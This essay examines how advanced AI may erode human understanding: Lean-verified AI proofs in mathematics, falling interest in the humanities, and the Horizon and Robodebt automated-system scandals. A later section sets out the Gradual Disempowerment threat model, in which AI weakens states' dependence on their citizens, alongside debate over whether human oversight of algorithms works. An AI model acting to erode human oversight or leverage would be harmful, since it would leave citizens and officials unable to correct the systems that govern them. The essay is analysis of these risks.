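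On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns a function whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code instead of an ordinary paper. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

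### Why a checked proof may explain nothing

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for proofs in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel checks each step. The kernel can have bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that versions of it exist in several programming languages, and the same bug is unlikely to be in all of them.

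In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day after its release. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. Volunteers had also confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the Riemann Hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Experts had vetted that statement beforehand. Certifying the proof therefore still required people to understand what the hypothesis means, but not why it is true.

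A computer can prove a claim by checking every case without giving any reason why the claim is true. For example, any group of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers to each other. Six people form 15 pairs, and each pair either know each other or don't, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible patterns. A computer can go through them all and find such a trio in each one.

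If Ann is one of the six, at least three of the other five must either all know her or all be strangers to her. If three know her, and any two of those three know each other, then those two and Ann all know one another. Otherwise, the three are all strangers to one another. The same reasoning works, with the roles swapped, if at least three are strangers to her.

Someone who understands this can extend it to 17 people, any two of whom are friends, rivals or strangers. At least six of the other 16 have the same relation to Ann, say friendship. If any two of the six are friends, they form a trio of friends with her. If not, the six are all rivals or strangers to each other, and the result for six people applies to them. No computer could check every pattern for 17 people, because there are nearly 10⁶⁵ of them.

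Lean would accept both proofs for six people. This would guarantee that the theorem is true, but not that either proof contains an idea anyone can use again. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge's proof is so long and rough that nobody can yet tell whether it contains the new ideas mathematicians had hoped for.

A certificate doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match OpenAI's written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So mathematicians who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true may be studying an argument that nobody has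 certified.

International Business Times reported in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* that the October release also included a claim that the function in the Riemann Hypothesis has no zeros in a certain region. This claim follows from the full hypothesis, so since November its truth has not depended on OpenAI's proof. Mathematicians now have a reason to read that manuscript only if it contains a good idea.

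### Will mathematicians stay interested?

Many mathematicians have complained that they can't learn from these results. At a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, critics said that AI companies had flooded the field with almost impenetrable papers. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), an academic describes a senior colleague who looked up the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

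The Association for Human Mathematics called on mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The Czech newspaper e15 reported in *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* that the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin wept when he saw that the October release covered 16 problems he had worked on for years.

This resembles the start of what happened to foliations, but it is worse in one way, because mathematicians who left foliations could move to a neighbouring subject, while AI models are producing results in most areas at once. The models also produce results much faster than people can read them. OpenAI's average result took the computing equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If one mathematician needed a month to digest each of the 372 groups, the job would take 31 years. Many readers could share the work, but somebody would have to pay them, and mathematicians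 get credit mainly for new theorems and little for explaining a machine's. The few people rewriting the classification of finite simple groups have already spent more than four decades on that kind of work.

Some mathematicians have responded by doing more mathematics, including those who improved on the Erdős result. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, citing New Scientist, reports that in December outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs also solved a harder problem about computer circuits than the one the model had been given. They had to understand the field to recognize the proof's value.

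In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises clearer papers and money for workshops on understanding major AI results. These measures would be closer to Thurston's second approach than to his first. AI models could also explain the proofs, much as Thurston's notes explained his. But seminar groups told Thurston they had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section. It's uncertain whether students who can get an answer in seconds would do the same, since people in short experiments sometimes gave up sooner after using AI.

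All these reactions come from people who learned mathematics before machines could do research. A few months of their behaviour can't show whether teenagers will still want to become mathematicians.

### Philosophy and the humanities

Interest in the humanities was falling well before chatbots. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that the number of humanities bachelor's degrees awarded in the United States fell by about a quarter between 2012 and 2022. Students who graduated in 2022 had chosen their subjects years before ChatGPT came out. Rising tuition fees and worries about jobs after the 2008 financial crisis are more likely to have caused the decline.

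Reading has declined too. Jessica Bone and colleagues found in American time-use surveys that 28 per cent of people read for pleasure on an average day in 2004, but 16 per cent did in 2023. Among American 13-year-olds, the share who said they read for fun almost every day fell from 27 per cent in 2012 to 14 per cent in late 2022. Smartphones and streaming may explain part of the decline, but chatbots arrived too late to explain much of it.

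To find an effect of AI, researchers would have to show that these declines sped up after 2022, and more so among heavy AI users. Even that would be hard to interpret, because a student might drop philosophy either because AI can write the essays or because she thinks a computing degree will be safer in an economy full of AI. Degrees and reading are also indirect measures, since people can argue about free will without enrolling in a course, and some now do so with a chatbot.

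The fall in degrees gives Russell some support, because students seem to have moved away from subjects they thought would not pay, but it was slower than the rapid decay he fears. If the number of graduates kept falling by a quarter every ten years, it would halve in about 24 years. That is still only a generation, and pleasure reading has been falling at about the same rate. If AI does reduce interest in inherited ideas, it will add to a decline that had already begun.

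### Understanding for its own sake

Even if machines can prove the theorems and people lose nothing practical by not following the proofs, there may still be a reason to learn them. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that understanding is worth having for itself because it is an achievement, meaning a success that someone owes to their own ability, usually by overcoming a difficulty. A climber and a helicopter passenger may enjoy the same view from a summit, but only the climber has achieved anything. In the same way, working out why six people are enough to guarantee a trio is an achievement, but knowing it because Lean accepted a proof is not.

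Critics can reply that some achievements are worthless, such as working hard to understand exactly how the blades of grass on a lawn are arranged. So the value of understanding must depend partly on its subject, and a defender can say that the structure of numbers or the basis of fairness matters more than a lawn. No experiment could settle this, but the view is plausible because most people, given two lives with the same comfort and the same true beliefs, would probably prefer the one in which they also saw why some of those beliefs were true.

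Bernard Suits imagined what people would do with such a preference in *The Grasshopper* (1978). In his utopia, machines meet every need and all the answers are already on record. He concluded that people would play games, which he defined as voluntary attempts "to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Someone who wanted to do science could still do it by refusing to look up the answer, as people do with a crossword. Suits also worried that people might find life pointless if they came to believe that they were only playing. Thurston's account of mathematics gives some support to that worry. He wrote of real joy in mathematics, but added that what people enjoy depends on others, and that most mathematicians struggle to stay excited about a subject when no colleagues share their interest.

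Even if people continued to pursue theoretical and philosophical understanding, few might do so. A small group could preserve the knowledge, as in Henrich's model, and chess suggests that such groups can stay enthusiastic for decades. But if understanding is good for the person who has it, a society in which a thousand people understand an idea has less of that good than one in which a million do, unless the others understand something equally worthwhile.

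The harm in leaving an idea to enthusiasts depends on the idea. Most people have never understood the mathematics of foliations, and they would lose nothing if it became a hobby for fifty enthusiasts. Far more people have some grasp of why a court should hear both sides, or why a trial of a new medicine needs a comparison group. They use these ideas on juries, at elections and in arguments with each other. A small group of enthusiasts could preserve the reasons, but other people would still need to understand them to make their own arguments.

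## Public systems that officials and citizens do not understand

The argument's sixth premise is that a loss of understanding matters, partly because people could no longer judge the systems that govern them. How much they need to understand depends on what they are judging. A juror who knows why a court should hear both sides can notice when a trial is unfair, but she may not know whether the computer records in front of her are accurate.

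### What people need to know to object

People can understand a public system's purpose, its rules, its reliability or its inner workings. A speed camera's purpose is to prevent accidents, and its rule might be a limit of 50 kilometres an hour. Its reliability is how often it records the correct speed, and its inner workings are the radar and the software.

A driver who wants to contest a speeding fine needs to know the speed limit and how to appeal, and it helps to know that cameras make mistakes. If she wants the camera removed, she needs to ask whether it has prevented any accidents. The official who sends out the fines needs to know what can cause a false reading, such as a lorry in the next lane, and needs the authority to cancel a fine. A court needs evidence that this particular camera was working on the day of the alleged offence. None of them has to understand the radar if they can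 consult someone who does and who doesn't work for the police or the manufacturer.

Two public scandals show what can happen when these conditions fail. They are evidence about how institutions defer to automated systems, but neither involved advanced AI, and both happened too quickly to show a loss of knowledge over generations.

### Horizon and the British Post Office

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from a Fujitsu company. Sub-postmasters, who run branches under contract, had to repay shortfalls in their accounts. Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. In one fault that became public in 2015, a screen froze while a sub-postmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash. She kept pressing the key, Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

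According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Introduction* (2025), some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that had never happened. The Inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew this or should have. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" and, between 2000 and 2013, used that data to prosecute sub-postmasters and their staff in England and Wales.

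Until 2000, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed this requirement on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it wasn't.

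That burden was hard to meet in practice because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records a defendant would need. Seema Misra, who was accused of stealing about £74,000, knew she hadn't taken the money. She hired a computer expert but couldn't show how the software had gone wrong. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for records of faults elsewhere, didn't get what they needed, and failed to have the trial stopped. She went to prison in 2010 while pregnant.

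The presumption also concerns how reliable the software is in general, while the court needs to know how likely it is that a particular shortfall is real. Suppose 12,000 branches settle their accounts every month, which makes 144,000 sets of accounts a year, and the software wrongly reports a shortfall in one set out of 10,000. That produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If sub-postmasters steal equally rarely, there are also about 14 thefts, so about half of the shortfalls that lead to an accusation are false, even though the software is right 99.99 per cent of the time. Stephen Mason, a barrister who specialises in electronic evidence, objects to the presumption on more basic grounds. He writes in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) that technologists have never accepted that all software is reliable.

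Sub-postmasters complained almost from the start. One of them, Alan Bates, traced most of a shortfall of about £6,000 to entries that Horizon had duplicated. The Post Office ended his contract in 2003. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the magazine published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009. Bates and others formed a campaign group that year. About 555 people eventually sued. The Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting them, and in 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main claims. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry records that in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions that had depended on Horizon data. Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

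By the end of September 2026, the government had paid about £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The Inquiry's first volume mainly covers the harm people suffered and their compensation, and leaves a fuller account of who was responsible to later volumes.

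Fujitsu's engineers knew about the faults, and sub-postmasters could see that the figures made no sense. The courts deferred to the software because of a legal rule, and the Post Office insisted it was accurate even though some of its own people knew it was not. The correction still depended on people who could do the accounts themselves. If Bates had never learned bookkeeping, he would have had only his own word to set against the software's figures.

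### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was a much simpler system. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes it as an automated debt-collection system that the government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover welfare payments. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax office had annual figures. Robodebt averaged these across the fortnights and, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt a 'stain on Australia's soul'*, treated the averages as people's actual earnings.

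Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above $100. A woman is unemployed for 13 fortnights and claims the full $500 each fortnight. She then finds work, stops claiming, and earns $1,600 a fortnight for the remaining 13. She owes nothing. But if the agency averages her annual income of $20,800 over all 26 fortnights, it gets $800 a fortnight. It then calculates that each payment should have been $350 lower and demands 13 × $350 = $4,550. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, who analysed the method for the official inquiry, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes steady earnings, which students and people without regular full-time work often don't have.

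The woman would have to find old payslips, some from as far back as 2010, to clear her name. Like the sub-postmasters, she had to disprove the figure the software produced. But in this case the software worked as officials had designed it to. Testing it would not have revealed the problem, which was that the law didn't allow the government to establish a debt in this way.

Government lawyers knew this early on. Bill Shorten, the minister who later took over the portfolio, said in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* that the first legal advice was that the scheme didn't comply with the legislation. His party had opposed the scheme, but the inquiry's findings support this claim. From 2016, an administrative tribunal questioned averaging in a series of cases. In March 2017, one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, gave detailed reasons why debts based on averaging were unlawful.

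The department did not appeal the tribunal's rulings against it, and it kept sending demands. An appeal would have made the cases public, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, whereas the tribunal's first-level decisions went unpublished. Each successful claimant got a ruling about one debt, and the next person to receive a demand had no way of finding that ruling.

Lawsuits eventually ended the scheme. Officials cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt after she sued, which left the court little to decide. In November 2019, the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had seized. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

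A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in 2023. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists its main criticisms, including how little interest officials took in whether the scheme was legal and how far they went to please ministers who wanted savings. The commissioner also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the legal problem, and noted that the ombudsman and other watchdogs had not hindered the scheme. In June 2026, the judge in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration" and approved a new settlement because of evidence the commission had uncovered.

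Officials running Robodebt deferred mostly to ministers and to each other, so the scheme is weak evidence that officials defer to machines. The software let them send demands on a scale that no office of human investigators could have managed. Robodebt is better evidence that explaining how a system works isn't enough. Anyone can understand division by 26, but for an objection to succeed, a person also had to know what the law required, and somebody in power had to listen.

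### Danaher's threat of algocracy

More advanced systems may have no simple step for a critic to point to. John Danaher, a legal philosopher at the University of Galway, examined this problem in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government in which algorithms structure or make the decisions. He argues that public decisions are not legitimate just because they have good results; people must also be able to take part in the procedures that produce them and understand the reasons for them. People can do neither if a system's reasoning is beyond them, even if its decisions are excellent.

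Danaher separates hidden decisions from opaque ones. A decision is hidden when people don't know that a system has collected their data or used it against them. It is opaque when they know about the system but can't understand why it reached its result. Disclosure would deal with the first problem but not the second, which he considers more serious. He doubts that societies can or should refuse to use such systems, because their benefits are real. He also considers ways to live with them, such as improving people's mental abilities, but isn't confident that these would restore meaningful participation.

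British criminal justice may soon be an example. Prosecutors must give the defence any material that might help it. According to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, an average fraud case contains more than four million documents, and police are to use AI to sort and summarise evidence. Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* points out that prosecutors will rely on systems they did not build and may not fully understand. Misra's lawyers at least knew to ask for the missing fault records. If software had classed those records as irrelevant among four million other files, perhaps neither side would have known they existed.

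One reply to Danaher is that people are opaque too. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics demand more transparency from algorithms than from human judges and officials, whose stated reasons may not be their real ones. That is true, but an appeal court only needs to be able to test the reasons a judge gives against the law and the evidence, whether or not they are her real ones. A system whose reasons nobody can test this way is worse than a judge with hidden motives.

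Another reply is that people can contest a decision without understanding the whole system. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017 that systems should give counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have got the loan if you had earned $5,000 more". An applicant can use this even if the model has a billion parameters. But such an explanation would have done little for the woman with the false debt. She could have learned that she would owe nothing if her annual income had been lower, but she needed to learn that the calculation ignored when she had earned the money. Counterfactual explanations can help people satisfy a rule or spot a wrong entry, but they are much less useful to people who think the rule is wrong.

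Danaher's argument is also compatible with indirect legitimacy. An elected parliament could choose a system that few people understand, pay independent experts to test it and keep the power to remove it. Citizens accept medicines on roughly these terms. But they would still need to know what they wanted the system to achieve, and enough experts would need to be able to judge it without relying on it.

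### Whether institutions serve people who are not needed

Even citizens who understand a system may have no way to make the government change it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions have served people reasonably well partly because the institutions depended on people. States needed workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out orders, and these people could bargain or refuse. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may give people more influence than voting does.

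*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI is likely to weaken governments' dependence on their citizens step by step. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens productive, and one with automated police has less reason to worry about whether officers will obey. The closest existing comparison in the paper is the rentier state, which lives off oil or similar income and can ignore its people. As AI takes over more of government, citizens would also find decisions harder to understand or criticise, and anyone reviewing those decisions might need more AI to do so.

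If states built schools partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers, they may spend less on schools once they need neither. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and individuals to cut back on training even earlier, as soon as they think a skill will be automated.

The historical part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument is plausible but contested. Agustina Paglayan, a political scientist they cite, found that rulers often expanded primary schooling after internal unrest in order to teach obedience. Such rulers might keep schools open in an automated economy, but not to promote understanding. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined long historical records in 2011 and found no general tendency for wealth from oil and other resources to make countries less democratic. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. Pensioners also do well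 in many democracies because they vote, even though the state no longer needs their labour. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that all these protections still depend on human officials and soldiers, and that no state has yet been able to do without such people.

Nor does human participation guarantee much. Robodebt had plenty of human officials who could have refused, and for four years it continued.

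The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the argument leaves out how societies fight back. He says that in such scenarios every feedback makes things worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In his view, people respond to what they expect from a technology as well as to what it does, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. People who expect to lose power could therefore start movements and conflicts that change the outcome long before AI could replace everybody.

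This is a fair criticism of any forecast that treats disempowerment as the natural course of events, but it applies less to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider resistance. They argue that people would fail to notice and coordinate because companies made rich by AI would use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička shows that more futures are possible, but doesn't show how likely resistance is to succeed. The sub-postmasters organised and won, but it took them about twenty years against a single organisation, in courts staffed by people.

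### Why most citizens never learned how the system works

People have always had good reasons not to study public systems. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs explained why a sensible voter may stay uninformed. Economists call this rational ignorance. Suppose a tax reform would be worth $5,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Studying the reform might take her 20 hours, and even if it were certain to change her vote for the better, it would be worth only a twentieth of a cent to her.

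The calculation changes if she cares about other people. If the better policy is worth $100 to each of 50 million citizens, her vote has an expected value of $500 to the country. That might justify 20 hours of work, but almost all of the benefit goes to others, as it does when the programmer posts her solution online.

Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter compared American surveys from the 1940s to around 1990 and found that people's average knowledge of politics had hardly changed, even though later respondents had spent far longer at school. This is one of the few measurements on this subject that cover about two generations. It counts against the idea that citizens once understood their institutions well and are now about to lose that understanding. It also suggests that easier access to information may not help much on its own, since television arrived during the same period.

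People have much more reason to learn how a system works when it accuses them personally, but even then learning may not be worth the cost. The Robodebt figures average just under $2,000 a person, and a lawyer could easily have cost more. Someone who paid to be rid of the problem may have made a reasonable choice, but because hundreds of thousands of people did so, the government kept $750 million it had no right to.

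AI could make such demands much easier to challenge. Claimants could use a chatbot to explain a demand in plain language, work out the debt fortnight by fortnight and draft an appeal within minutes, at almost no cost. If its legal information were reliable, the chatbot could also point out that averaging looked unlawful. With this help, many more people might have objected in 2016.

But people learn about public systems largely because they have to deal with them, and AI can also remove that need. If an assistant files the appeal and the money comes back, the person using it may never find out what went wrong. If 381,000 assistants had each got one debt cancelled, the government could have quietly repaid everyone who objected and kept charging everyone else, much as it did with the tribunal's rulings. The scheme ended because a public case established a principle.

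Which effect is larger probably depends on whether anyone collects the individual complaints. A legal charity that saw thousands of similar appeals could spot the pattern sooner than any single claimant. No study has yet followed citizens long enough to show whether AI help leaves them knowing more or less about how they are governed.

### Legal duties of human oversight

Lawmakers have responded partly by giving citizens a right to an explanation. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had applied its rules to her data. The company did not have to disclose the system's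 inner workings, and a complicated formula would not be enough.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and let independent experts examine the agencies' rules and algorithms. It also recommends that tribunals publish important first-level rulings on social security. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle. Publishing the rulings may be the most useful of them, because everyone else could then see how one person's objection succeeded.

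In January 2025, the British government asked whether courts should keep the presumption that computers work. It suggested that any reform should cover software that generates evidence, including accounting programs and AI, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. Excluding breathalysers would spare the courts many disputes over drink-driving, but breathalysers also use software to calculate their results.

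The EU's AI Act sets rules to help officials oversee high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, companies must design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as deciding on welfare benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

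The EU AI Act classifies software that reclaims benefits as high-risk, but its definition of AI excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. Robodebt's averaging and most of Horizon would therefore probably have fallen outside the Act.

Awareness may also do little good, since neither training nor instructions have been found to reliably prevent automation bias. In a 2022 article, the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. He argued that a nominal overseer can even make matters worse by making a faulty system look acceptable and taking the blame when it fails. He proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system. Agencies could get that evidence by planting errors, like the fake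 weapons in airport X-ray scans, but they would have to repeat the test with each new intake of officials, who may never have decided a case by hand.
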